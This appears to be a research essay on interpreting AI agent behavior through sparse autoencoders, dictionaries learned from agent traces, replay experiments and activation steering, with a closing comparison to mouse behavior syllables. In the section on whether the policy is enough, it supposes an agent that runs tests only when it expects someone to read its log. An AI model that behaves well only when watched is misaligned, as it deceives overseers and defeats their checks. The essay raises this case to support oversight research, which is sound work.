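An automatic score for a feature's description usually measures whether a language model can use the description to predict where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model must have learned anything for its features to score well. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each SAE. For the larger models, the features scored about as well as those from the trained versions. Scores fell nearly to chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

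A random network gives the same word a similar representation each time, so an SAE can find features for individual words, and those are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. The descriptions of the random models' features were therefore accurate, but they described the text rather than anything the models had learned.

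Korznikov and colleagues ran a related test with a trained model but kept part of the SAE random or nearly so. The table compares these SAEs with normal ones on Gemma 2 2B.

| Measure | Normal SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

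One of the partly random SAEs could still learn a lot. Its atoms had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, but an atom at that limit can also have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction. Random vectors in a space with over 2,000 dimensions usually have a similarity near zero. Even so, the results show that the usual scores barely distinguish a good dictionary from a much worse one.

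This problem could be more severe for behavior features, because any atom made from named events will be easy to describe, whether or not it corresponds to a habit. The natural control is to shuffle the events within each run and train a second dictionary on the shuffled runs. Shuffling keeps the number of edits and tests but destroys their order. The earlier nine-event trace, S R R E T E T E U, has three edits and two tests. In a random order, "edit, test" would occur 3 × 2 / 9 = 0.67 times on average, compared with twice in the real trace. The pair would still be common across thousands of shuffled runs with many edits and tests, so the second dictionary might also contain a "test loop". An atom that appears in both dictionaries with similar weights may reflect only how often agents edit and test. The first and last events should stay in place, or the shuffled runs would be unrealistic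 for reasons unrelated to habits.

A stricter control would generate artificial runs from a table of how often each event follows each other event. These runs would have realistic pairs of events but no routines longer than two events. If dictionary learning also found "reproduce the bug, find the code, fix it, test again" in the artificial runs, finding it in real runs would not be evidence that agents follow a routine of that length. A researcher could also build random atoms from common pairs, mix them with the learned atoms, and have people name them all without knowing which are which. If the random atoms got equally good names, the names would not be evidence for the dictionary.

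### Simple baselines and unknown concepts

SAEs have often done worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. Korznikov and colleagues cite two such results from 2025, the benchmark AxBench and a report by researchers at Google DeepMind. Chanin and colleagues tested how well SAE features and linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labeled activations, recognize the first letter of a word. None of the SAEs matched the probes. Absorption probably explains part of the gap, since a feature that is inactive on "short" will always miss that word.

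Results are better when the SAE's training data match the task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The researchers built a reference dictionary from labeled examples, with vectors for the names and their order. Some SAEs trained on such sentences were about as effective as the reference dictionary for changing the names in the model's activations. The researchers also saw SAEs split what seemed to be a single concept into many features. For agents, this suggests training dictionaries on traces of the work that people want to oversee, and comparing the atoms with a small set of patterns written by hand.

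*Position* attributes this mixed record to the difference between known and unknown concepts. People who already know the concept they are looking for can label examples and train a classifier on the full data, and adding an SAE can only lose information. If they don't know, they have nothing to label, and a list of candidate features can be valuable even if many are flawed. The tests in which SAEs do worse than probes or prompts mostly start from a known concept. In the Diplomacy study, by contrast, an SAE in a reader model revealed duplicate messages that nobody had thought to search for.

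The argument is convincing for activations, where the alternative to an SAE is often thousands of unreadable coordinates. It is weaker for traces, because sorting simple counts to find the pairs or short sequences that one agent overuses most could reveal many of the same habits. A fair comparison would give reviewers either the atoms or an equally long list of common sequences, and count how many real and previously unknown behaviors they find. It should include some rare behaviors planted by the researchers, because the recovery results suggest that a dictionary is most likely to fail on these.

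## Does a behavior feature keep its meaning across agents and readers?

It is doubtful that an atom supports the same conclusion about different agents, or that different people would give it the same name. Both would have to be true for an overseer to learn one dictionary's atoms once and use them for all agents. In the largest study of coding agents, errors were associated with failure for about half of the agents and with success for the other half. When people label agents' behavior in fine detail, they often choose different labels.

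### One signal, 126 agents

When two agents use different models and different scaffolds, it is hard to tell which of the two causes a difference in their behavior. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, cites an earlier comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one scaffold with DeepSeek-V3 in another, which could not separate the two causes.

Ma and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the model and the scaffold. They collected 64,380 public runs on 500 bug reports from SWE-bench, covering 43 scaffolds and 126 combinations of model and scaffold. They compared 33 models in one scaffold, and compared six to eight scaffolds for each of Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. With the model fixed, the scaffold accounted for 17% to 90% of the variance in measures such as the share of actions that were edits.

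They then calculated how each behavior relates to success within each configuration, using a statistic r. For a solved run and a failed run picked at random, r is the probability that the solved run has the lower value minus the probability that it has the higher one. For run length, r averages 0.32, so the solved run is shorter in about 66% of pairs.

The table counts the configurations in which r is positive or negative, out of 119 with enough solved and failed runs.

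| Measure | Lower value goes with success | Higher value goes with success |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to an earlier two-step pattern | 113 | 3 |
| Number of turns | 111 | 4 |
| Variety of three-step sequences | 106 | 9 |
| Switching back and forth between patterns | 102 | 8 |
| Variety of two-step sequences | 100 | 13 |
| Repeating the same kind of step three times | 95 | 18 |
| Share of exploration | 61 | 44 |
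| Share of edits | 60 | 42 |
| Error rate | 47 | 48 |
| Share of patterns that involve a step after an error | 37 | 63 |
| Share of tests | 29 | 55 |

Ma and colleagues consider the direction stable for the first five measures and unstable for the rest. The stable five overlap a lot, and the researchers treat them as one finding, that simpler runs succeed more often. The direction was also unstable for some common rules of good practice. Running a test after an edit was associated with success in 50 configurations and with failure in 33.

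Chance would produce a similarly even split for error rate if errors had no relation to success in any configuration. With 500 runs, half of them solved, chance can easily move r by up to 0.1 in either direction. But Ma and colleagues estimate that 69% of the variation in r between configurations is more than chance can explain. If every configuration had 500 runs, half of them solved, this would correspond to real effects of roughly 0.08. The solved run would then have the lower error rate in about 54% of pairs for one typical agent and 46% for another. So the reversal is probably real, but error rate is a weak sign of success or failure for most of these agents.

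The scaffold explains some of the disagreement. It accounts for 64% of the variation in how strongly run length relates to success, while the model family accounts for 10%. The scaffold's share is well above chance, although even randomly shuffled scaffold labels account for 33% on average. For error rate, the scaffold accounts for only 36%, and neither the scaffold nor the model clearly explains the reversals. The effects of scaffold and model family are also hard to separate completely, since most scaffolds appear with only one model family.

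Ma and colleagues suggest that errors are a normal part of persistent repair in scaffolds with quick cycles of editing and testing, but a sign that the agent is lost in scaffolds with long, open-ended runs. This explanation is plausible but untested. Each configuration solved a somewhat different set of tasks, so differences in task difficulty could also reverse a correlation.

Even when the direction is stable, a fixed threshold may not transfer from one scaffold to another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares five models in three scaffolds. On GAIA's second difficulty level, the agents averaged 22.0 actions in one scaffold, 8.8 in another and 6.4 in the third, so a run of ten actions would be short in the first and long in the third.

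The direction may also change with the tasks. In *GRADE*, Zhao (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict failure from a run's size, measured by its numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. Zhao trained it on five collections of traces and tested it on a sixth. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. The AUC was only 0.436 when the sixth collection was a set of customer-service traces and 0.359 when it was a set of coding traces. When Zhao trained and tested within each of these collections, the same four counts gave 0.619 and 0.663. Run size therefore helped predict failure in both, but the relationship learned from the other collections was in the wrong direction.

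*Automata from Agent Traces* reports a more encouraging result. Its state-machine features predicted failure on SWE-agent traces with an AUC of 0.780 when the training data came from the same dataset, and 0.765 when it came from three others. One of the three also consisted of coding tasks, which may have helped. When SWE-agent was the training data and that coding dataset was the test data, simpler features did better than the state-machine features (0.682 compared with 0.648).

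### What a correlation with success leaves out

These results all concern what a behavior implies about success, which is only one sense of its meaning. An atom for "edit, then test" can describe the same events in every agent even if it correlates with success in one and failure in another. Success may also be the wrong outcome for an overseer to look at, since a dishonest agent can complete its task.

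The meaning of a description can also change between scaffolds, though less obviously. Ma and colleagues count each model call as one turn in most scaffolds, but in Agentless they count a whole stage of its script as one turn. Two events with the same symbol may therefore represent very different amounts of work.

The same atom may also reflect a choice in one agent and a fixed routine in another. Ma and colleagues could relate "explore before the first edit" to success in only 40 configurations, mainly because the pattern hardly varied between runs in many of the others.

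### One dictionary or many

A separate dictionary for each scaffold would avoid some of these problems. Its atoms would fit that scaffold's tools and usual behavior, and nobody would need to check whether they apply elsewhere. But each dictionary would be learned from much less data. In Ma and colleagues' collection, mini-swe-agent has 16,522 runs, while the other 42 scaffolds average about 1,140 each. A behavior that occurs in one run in 1,000 would appear about once in a typical scaffold's data and 64 times in the whole collection. Separate dictionaries would also be hard to compare, because even two dictionaries learned from the same data can contain different atoms.

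The alternative is to learn one set of atoms from all the traces and interpret them separately for each agent. The entry for "edit, then test" would describe the behavior once and then give, for each agent configuration, its frequency, its relation to success and a few examples. An overseer could then see that an agent tests less than it did last month, without assuming that more testing is better.

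Sharing atoms also has drawbacks. Mini-swe-agent accounts for 26% of the runs, so its habits would strongly influence the dictionary unless researchers gave it less weight. Some atoms would mostly identify a scaffold, since changing the scaffold alone greatly affected every kind of action that Ma and colleagues measured. Separate interpretations also require enough runs from each agent. With 500 runs of an agent, a relationship weaker than about 0.1 is hard to distinguish from none, and a newly updated agent may have no runs.

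Sharing atoms but interpreting them separately still seems the better default, because pooling helps most with rare behaviors, which are often important for oversight. A scaffold with very unusual tools could also have a few atoms of its own.

Larger atoms might reduce the number of separate interpretations. In traces of web agents, Lu and colleagues found that clicking a visible button was associated with success, while clicking and then declaring the task complete without checking was associated with failure. An atom for clicks alone would mix the two, so feature splitting would be useful here.

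### Who names the atoms?

Even if an atom matches the same events in every agent, its name depends on who reads the examples. In Act·ONOMY, a three-level taxonomy by Gao and colleagues, agreement falls quickly as labels become more specific. A language model proposed labels for descriptions of agents from research papers, and six researchers accepted, changed or rejected them.

After clarifying ambiguous definitions, two of the researchers labeled 20 new sentences from papers and reached a kappa of 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions. Real traces were harder to label consistently, as the table shows.

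| Level | Two people | Three models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.66–0.79 |
| 46 sub-actions | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.56–0.64 |
| 120 finer categories | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.27–0.33 |

At the finest level, the models agree with each other far more than people do. The columns come from different samples, and the models' figures include only passages that all three picked out, which probably raises them. Still, the gap is large. It doesn't show whether the models are right. They may share habits of interpretation, but a model agrees with a person about as well as another person does, and people don't have a settled answer at this level of detail for the models to match.

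Agreement can also be high when a label is too broad. In *Canonical Procedural Actions*, two separate runs of a language model labeled 32 customer-service traces using 24 labels, with an overlap of 0.982. Replacing all 24 labels with a single one raised the overlap slightly, to 0.986, so agreement can't be used to decide how specific labels should be. Both runs used one label, for asking the customer for input, in the same 72 places, but both also reported that it covered quite different requests, including asking the customer to choose an option and asking for permission to act. An overseer who wants to know whether the agent had permission would need to tell these requests apart.

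AutoTraceGT, the system by Lu and colleagues, uses language models to both create and name the categories. One model attaches short labels and quotations to events in individual traces. Another groups the labels from a batch of traces into categories, and a third merges these into a running codebook. The process stops when two batches in a row add few new categories.

Lu and colleagues compared AutoTraceGT's codebooks with lists of failure types that experts had made from the same kinds of traces. The codebooks covered 75.0% of the human failure types for household tasks, 73.7% for research questions and 90.9% for online shopping. A single prompt to the same model covered 54.5% to 63.6%. These percentages are rough, because the human lists have 15, 11 and 10 types, and none of the codebooks' three percentages matches a whole number of types. A language model judged which categories matched,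 although two people who checked 100 of its decisions found that it was too strict more often than too lenient.

The codebooks also contained 17 categories that the experts' lists lacked. Two reviewers considered all 17 to be real behaviors and agreed that 14 were related to failure. In one category, the agent announces a new plan but carries on as before, which an atom learned only from tool calls would miss.

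Compression, as in Oderinwale's ProcGrep, works quite differently, since it finds units but gives them no names. The table compares the three approaches.

| Vocabulary | Coverage | Agreement | New behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly human (Act·ONOMY) | No new actions in papers held back for testing, but new fine categories still appear | Good for 10 labels, poor for 120 | Someone has to notice and add them |
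| Language models (AutoTraceGT) | 74–91% of human failure types | Repeated runs give similar codebooks | 17 categories missing from the human lists |
| Compression (ProcGrep) | Every event in the alphabet | Identical on every run, with a fixed rule for ties | Frequent sequences only, without names |

No one has compared all three approaches on the same traces, so we can't tell from the table which is best. Each is weak where another is strong, which suggests combining them. An algorithm could define the atoms and apply them consistently, language models could propose names, and people could check the most important names.

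A richer codebook isn't always more useful. Lu and colleagues also used their categories to predict failure from the first half of a trace. On customer-service tasks, categories from a simple prompt with a few examples gave better predictions than theirs with all four models they tried.

### How to test a name

A good way to test a name is to have someone who has only the name predict when the atom is active in new traces. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a procedure for testing names of activation features that would also work well for behavior traces. One language model names a feature from examples with strong and weak activations. Another receives only the name and excerpts from different texts, and predicts whether the feature is active in each. The excerpts include up to 50 where the feature is active, 50 random ones where it is inactive, and up to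 50 near misses, where it is inactive but a similar feature is active.

The near misses are important because random inactive windows are often too easy to tell apart from active ones. Suppose an atom is active when an agent submits after an untested edit, and someone names it "submits its work". The name fits all 50 active windows. If 5 of 50 random inactive windows also contain a submission, predictions based on the name are right in 95 of 100 cases. But if all 50 inactive windows are near misses, in which the agent edited, tested and then submitted, the name fits those too, and the predictions are right only half the time.

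The test should also include windows that fit the atom's name but may not activate it, such as one where the agent edits a file, rereads it and submits. Random sampling would rarely find these windows, so a researcher would have to search for them. If the name can be written as an exact search, the researcher can compare it with the atom on every trace without a language model.

Researchers can also create near misses by editing the record. Inserting a test between an edit and a submission should switch the atom off, while adding a search at the beginning should not. This takes little compute because researchers can recalculate the atom's weight without running the agent again.

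Names that refer to connections between steps need a stricter control. Zhao reconstructed which earlier steps each step had used, then rewired these links at random while keeping the number of links per step. Within each of the six collections, the real links did not predict failure reliably better than the rewired ones. Two of the four measures could not change under rewiring, so the test might have missed a real difference. But if an atom named "reuses an earlier result" is equally active in rewired traces, its name should refer only to the number of links.

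The new traces should come from different tasks, and ideally from different scaffolds. The final test of *Canonical Procedural Actions* used new traces, but 16 of its 26 tasks had already appeared while the researchers were developing the labels. A name that works in one scaffold and fails in another may still be useful if its dictionary entry records where it applies.

Keeping judgments out of feature names would also help. "Persistent repair" and "stuck in a loop" could both describe an agent that keeps editing after failed tests, and Ma and colleagues' results suggest that the better name might depend on the agent. "Edits again after a failed test" is accurate in either case.

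## What can a behavior feature be faithful to?

A feature named "tests before submitting" could describe what a log contains, what an agent tends to do, or part of how the agent decides what to do. Even if the name passes every test on new traces, it can mislead an overseer who reads too much into it. Most of the evidence from agent traces so far concerns only what the logs contain.

### Record, policy and mechanism

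A feature is faithful to the record if it correctly describes what happened in the logged runs. An agent's policy is how likely it is to take each possible action, given everything it has received so far. A feature is faithful to the policy if it correctly predicts what the agent would do in other situations. It is faithful to the mechanism if it corresponds to part of the internal computation that produces the action.

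| Faithful to | Meaning of "tests before submitting" | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Record | In these runs, a test came between the last edit and the submission | Rebuild held-out traces from their sparse codes, and check the name against the events |
| Policy | The agent would also test under other instructions or with other files | Predict what the agent will do after a change in its situation, then make the change and rerun it |
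| Mechanism | Something inside the model leads it to test | Find matching activation features, suppress or amplify them, and see whether testing changes as predicted |

Held-out traces, which the algorithm did not use for learning, usually come from the same kinds of tasks and prompts as the others, so they reveal little about the policy. Let h be a situation, including the prompt and everything that has happened in the run, and let b be a behavior. Then

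frequency of b in the log = Σₕ p(h) π(b | h),

where p(h) is how often situation h occurs in the log, and π(b | h) is the probability that the agent does b in that situation. The frequency depends on the agent's policy and also on the situations it happened to meet.

Suppose two coding agents run tests before submitting. A careful agent does this to check its work, and an obedient agent does it only because it is instructed to. When the prompt includes the instruction, both test in 95% of runs. Without it, the careful agent tests in 90% of runs and the obedient one in 10%. If every logged run included the instruction, both agents would test equally often. If half the runs lacked it, the careful agent would test in 92.5% of runs and the obedient one in 52.5%. An overseer with such a log could compare the agents without rerunning them, although the comparison would be misleading if developers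 gave the instruction mainly on difficult tasks.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee faithfulness to the policy for activations either. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They replaced its activations with an SAE's reconstruction while the robot worked in simulation. At one layer, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance, yet the success rate fell from 68% to zero. At the least affected layer, it fell to 34.8%. Another model of this kind, π0.5, still succeeded in at least 95% of attempts when its activations were replaced in the same way. A trace dictionary can't fail in quite this way, because nobody feeds a reconstructed log back into an agent, but it can still leave out rare events that matter.

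### Same actions, different computations

A short argument shows why behavior features cannot establish the mechanism on their own:

1. Different internal computations can produce the same actions.
2. A behavior feature depends only on the recorded actions.
3. So if two computations produced the same recorded actions, they have the same behavior features.
4. Behavior features therefore can't reveal which of the two computations an agent used.

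The second premise is true by definition, and the third and fourth steps follow from the first two. Only the first premise is open to dispute, and it is clearly true as a general statement. For example, one program can calculate 7 × 8 by looking up the answer in a table and another by adding 7 eight times, and both return 56. Adding the agent's written reasoning to the record would provide more evidence, but the same argument would apply to the larger record, since different computations can also produce the same text.

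It is less clear how often this happens in agents. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* gives a plausible example, in which a robot's gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. The cause may be an error in the model's estimate of where the bowl is or in its timing of the grip, and the movement looks the same in both cases. The study tries to tell these apart by checking whether a feature for "gripper near the bowl" was active when the model commanded the gripper to close. Such features provide extra evidence, but the study's written diagnoses named the right category of failure for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures.

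Changing the situation can often separate agents whose logs look alike. To tell the careful agent from the obedient one, a researcher could remove the order to test and rerun each agent five times. The careful agent would have a more than 99% chance of testing in at least three reruns, and the obedient agent would have the same chance of testing in at most two. This works because the agents' policies differ, even though their original logs did not.

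Suppose two networks give every action the same probability in every possible situation but compute these probabilities differently. A researcher could not tell them apart by changing the prompt, the files or the tools, and would have to examine or alter their activations.

Behavior can still be evidence about mechanisms. If the adding program sometimes stopped one step early, it would return 49, which would be a strange mistake for a lookup table. Psychologists use errors and reaction times in much the same way. But this works only when the mechanisms make some observable difference and the log records it.

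### Is the policy enough?

One reply is that an overseer needs to know only the policy. If two networks would act identically in every situation, they would do the same good and the same harm, so knowing which computation one of them uses would not help an overseer decide whether to deploy it.

This seems right for networks whose policies are identical. In practice, an overseer knows only that two agents have behaved alike in the situations tried so far. Suppose the obedient agent also runs tests whenever it expects somebody to read the log. Rerunning it without the order would not expose this if it still expected somebody to read the log. The overseer would have to convince the agent that nobody would read it, which could be difficult. Evidence about the mechanism is most valuable when the situation that would reveal the difference between the agents is hard to create.

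More reruns help only to a limited extent. If an agent tests its work in each of 300 independent reruns, an overseer can be 95% confident that the agent skips testing in no more than about 1% of such situations. The overseer has no comparable guarantee for kinds of situations the reruns didn't include.

Mechanisms also matter to developers who plan to train a model further. The lookup table and the adding program give the same answers now, but correcting one entry in the table would change one answer, while correcting the adding procedure could change many. Similarly, two agents with the same policy could behave differently after the same training. Mechanisms matter less to someone who uses a fixed version of the agent for a narrow job.

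For behavior features, then, the policy is a realistic target. Reaching it requires experiments as well as logs.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

Software agents are convenient for such experiments because they act in separate steps. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) describes the basic procedure. A developer saves the agent's state before each decision, returns to the step where a problem may have begun, changes one element, and lets the agent continue from there. The developer also needs to restore the model's sampling settings where possible, since these affect how random its choices are.

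*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) uses this method to find the step that caused a run to fail. It replaces one action in the failed run with a corrected action, reruns everything after it, and checks whether the run now succeeds. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction is enough to turn failure into success.

In practice, a language model proposes the corrections. It sees the failed run, any error messages and the correct solution, and is told to make a minimal change without giving the solution away. Corrections are tried from the start of the run until one leads to success. Zhang and colleagues also inserted single errors into successful runs and checked whether the runs then failed. Across six agent systems and six datasets, the two methods produced over 2,000 failed runs with the decisive error labeled. They then trained a small model on these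 runs to find such errors, and it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18 percentage points on an existing benchmark.

The labels can be wrong because a rerun can succeed by luck. Suppose an agent would solve a task in 20% of reruns from any step without a correction. If a researcher tries ten steps in order, with one rerun each, the chance of at least one lucky success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Stopping at the first success also biases the labels toward early steps. The published procedure checks one rerun per corrected step, so it seems vulnerable to this problem, though how much depends on how often the agents succeed by chance. A correction may also reveal part of the solution despite the instructions.

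Later work includes better controls. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by how the proposed change affects the outcome. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that *ReplayRCA* compares each changed action with a placebo, which repeats the agent's original action from the same restored state. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) draws a new action from the agent's own policy at one step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. *VERSE* (2026) counts a repair only if a second replay also solves the task. It also reports that reading a trace reveals the kind of failure much more reliably than the step where it began, which is a good reason to run experiments before treating an atom as the cause of a failure.

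These studies mostly change an action and observe the consequences, which can show that skipping a test led to a broken patch. To find out when the agent skips tests, a researcher has to change the agent's situation and observe its next action. Both kinds of experiment use replay, but only the second directly tests whether a behavior feature is faithful to the policy. Better results after a prompt change, as in *Semantic Feature Analysis* and the Diplomacy experiment, are weaker evidence of faithfulness.

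For the atom "submit after an untested edit", a researcher could save the state just after an edit and continue from several versions of it. One version would be unchanged, to measure how often the agent skips the test anyway. Another could make the test suite take ten minutes, and a third could add a note that the last edit broke something. Before the researcher runs them, someone who knows only the atom's name and past examples would predict how often the agent will submit without testing in each. Accurate predictions would be evidence that the atom describes a stable tendency.

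If the agent wrote "I have to run the tests, as instructed" at step 2, deleting the instruction at step 4 would leave that reminder in the context. Removing an instruction therefore usually means rerunning the agent from the beginning, which gives up some control because the new run may reach a different edit. Restoring the environment can be even harder. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* examines which reconstructed states are good enough for later analysis, given randomness and hidden state. For instance, a restored shopping site might show the agent the same page while its database contains a different order.

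### What an agent's activations add

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) tried to read an agent's decisions from its activations just before each action. They passed the activations of two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, through existing SAEs. One linear probe used the resulting SAE features to predict whether the next step required a tool, and another predicted whether the tool call would be low, medium or high risk.

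The tool-need probe was 75.3% accurate for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. The risk probe was 90.3% and 88.5% accurate, only slightly better than always answering "low", which would have scored 88.8% and 86.7%. But the probe correctly identified 49 of 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma, and always answering "low" would have missed all of them.

The tool-need probe probably doesn't detect the agent's decision. Its labels come from the reference solution, so it learned to predict what the task requires. In a replay of 760 episodes, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about 75% of these omissions. In the main test, it flagged 74% of all steps that needed a tool. If it detected the agent's next action, it should flag a much smaller share of the omissions. The probe is useful for catching omissions because its predictions can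 differ from the agent's actions, but a classifier that takes the conversation text as input might catch them too.

Tatsat and Shater also ran an ablation test, in which they set the most important features to zero. Removing ten features reversed the GPT-OSS probe's prediction in 4 of 10 steps. For Gemma, removing 200 features reversed only 1 of 10. Removing random features had almost no effect. The test confirms that the probe relies on those features, but it doesn't show whether the agent does, as they acknowledge, because they removed the features from the probe's input and not from the running model. They found that probes on the raw activations predicted better on held-out data. They prefer the SAE version because people can inspect its features, but the labels of the top GPT-OSS features, such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", don't explain much about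 why an agent needs a tool.

Changing the model's activations while it works is a more direct test. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tested an agent running Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. Yap trained probes on SAE features to recognize five traits, including autonomy, eagerness to use tools and willingness to take risks. Yap then turned each probe into a direction in the model's activations and added it at various strengths in 50 short scenarios. Adding the autonomy direction reduced questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and increased other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10.

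A direction can predict a trait well without producing it. Two probes that used the same SAE at the same layer predicted their traits almost equally well, with an R² of 0.795 for risk-taking and 0.792 for tool use (1 would be perfect prediction). Adding the tool-use direction raised the number of tool calls other than questions from 0.30 to 4.00 per scenario. Adding the risk direction mostly made the agent do less. In its best condition, 70% of scenarios had no tool calls, compared with 38% normally. One possible reason is that the labels came from prompts written to encourage or discourage each trait, so a probe can succeed by detecting the wording of the prompts.

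One measure in the same study is faithful to the record but misleading about the policy. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the agent asked the user no questions. The questions were counted correctly, but runs in which the agent did nothing at all also qualified, so "autonomy" was the wrong name for the measure. By this measure, the risk direction increased autonomy more than the autonomy direction did (1.29 standard deviations compared with 0.94, at the same strength).

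Yap also found that the five directions were nearly perpendicular to one another, although all of them made the agent ask less. This weakly supports the premise that different computations can produce the same behavior. The three directions that worked acted at different layers, so they could be successive stages of one computation. The resulting actions also differed in detail. With the autonomy direction, 48% of tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use direction, 88% were web searches. An alphabet with a symbol for each tool would separate the two, unlike one that recorded only "ask" and "act".

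A steering experiment that finds no effect is also hard to interpret. The autonomy direction had no significant effect when Yap added it only while the model was writing its answer, but it worked when Yap added it while the model was reading the prompt. Someone who had tried only the writing stage might have concluded that the direction was unrelated to autonomy.

### From behavioral events to internal features

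The robot study by Jin and colleagues works from behavior to activations, the direction that matters most here. Without using activations, the researchers first located turning points in the path of the robot's hand and grouped them into recurring events, such as grasping or releasing an object. They then searched for SAE features whose activity spiked or changed level around those events, and set these features to zero one at a time while the robot worked.

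| Features set to zero in OpenVLA | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 68.0% |
| Activity changes at events | 48.8% |
| High average activity near events | 63.8% |
| High average activity throughout the task | 63.5% |
| Random | 68.7% |

Knowing when events occurred in the behavior clearly helped identify features that OpenVLA depends on, but it did not help with π0.5. In the part of π0.5 that processes images and language, removing any single feature lowered success by less than three points on average. In the part that produces movements, removing a feature chosen by any of the three rankings usually reduced success to almost zero, so features chosen by timing were no more important than those with high average activity.

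A drop in task success after removing a feature doesn't show that the feature represents the event used to find it. Many of the selected features probably support movement in general, because removing them harmed other tasks about as much as the tasks they were selected for. More specific measurements are better evidence. When Jin and colleagues amplified one feature by half, π0.5 lifted a bowl 7.2 cm higher and still completed all 20 attempts. However, a feature from the random sample also added 6.1 cm.

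A feature may control an action in an unexpected way. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, holding a named feature at a high value made OpenVLA's arm move as named for 12 of 14 kinds of motion. But in π0.5, amplifying the feature named for movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The name correctly described when the feature was active, but not what amplifying it would do.

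Similar links exist in language models. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) used GPT-5 to label the sentences in which a model reflected on its earlier reasoning, then combined the SAE features most active in those sentences into one direction. Removing that direction from the activations made the model reflect less, and strengthening it made the model reflect more. On one math problem, the model reached the same answer either way, so a log of final answers would not have shown the change.

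Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, come closest to using simple behavior features in this way. In some comparisons, they mark the steps of a failed run where the agent repeated a command or triggered an error, and subtract the average activations of those steps from the average of the remaining steps. In others, they compare whole successful and failed runs. Adding the resulting directions to Qwen3-8B raised its success rate on simulated household tasks from 39.6% to 56.7%, though giving the agent written instructions from past runs raised it to 62.7%. The result suggests that differences visible in a log can help find useful directions in a model's activations. Testing the effect on a specific behavior would also require counting how often the agent repeated commands with and without the added directions.

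### Syllables of mouse behavior

The best precedent for matching learned units of behavior with internal activity comes from neuroscience. In *Mapping Sub-Second Structure in Mouse Behavior*, Wiltschko, Johnson and colleagues (2015) filmed mice with a depth camera and looked for short movements that the mice used repeatedly. Later papers call these movements syllables. The method uses a hidden Markov model that assigns each moment to just one syllable. A syllable, such as a dart or the first half of rearing up, typically lasts about a third of a second. In 25 mice exploring a round arena, 51 syllables accounted for 95% of the video frames.

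Wiltschko and colleagues tested these units much more thoroughly than anyone has tested units learned from agent traces. Their model predicted held-out video better than simpler models that lacked either the short movements or the regular transitions between them. Refitting it from 15 random starting points gave very similar syllables (an R² of 0.94), while worse models scored below 0.4. When they ran the method on artificial data with the same correlations as the real videos but no distinct movements, it found no well-separated syllables.

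When the researchers then released the smell of a fox, the mice froze. The model described this freezing, which looked like a new behavior, with existing syllables in a different order. One sequence of three freezing syllables occurred 716 times in 300 minutes with the smell and 17 times in 480 minutes without it. The syllables therefore remained useful even when the animals' behavior changed greatly. Researchers could evaluate an agent dictionary in the same way by removing a tool or introducing a failing test, then checking whether the old atoms still describe the new runs.

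Wiltschko and colleagues also used light to activate neurons in the motor cortex on one side of the brain, and on nearly every trial the mice performed one of two spinning syllables that did not occur in normal movement. This shows that the method can detect the effects of a change in the brain, but not that the brain uses syllables as units. A method that merely divided movement into convenient pieces could also detect the spinning.

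In *The Striatum Organizes 3D Behavior via Moment-to-Moment Action Selection*, Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2018) recorded neural activity in part of the striatum, a region involved in selecting actions, while mice moved freely. Each of 41 common syllables had a characteristic pattern of activity, and activity began to change 50 to 75 milliseconds before a new syllable started. This timing relationship disappeared when the researchers shuffled the data. They had learned the syllables from video alone, so the match with neural activity was not a product of how the syllables were defined.

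The match could also arise because the neurons track movement itself. Their activity also correlated with the animal's speed and height, and different syllables involve different speeds and heights. Markowitz and colleagues conclude that the striatum uses information about movement to identify syllables and put them in order. Mice with damage to the region no longer assembled syllables into normal sequences, which supports the claim about ordering. But damaging a whole region can't show that particular neurons represent a particular syllable.

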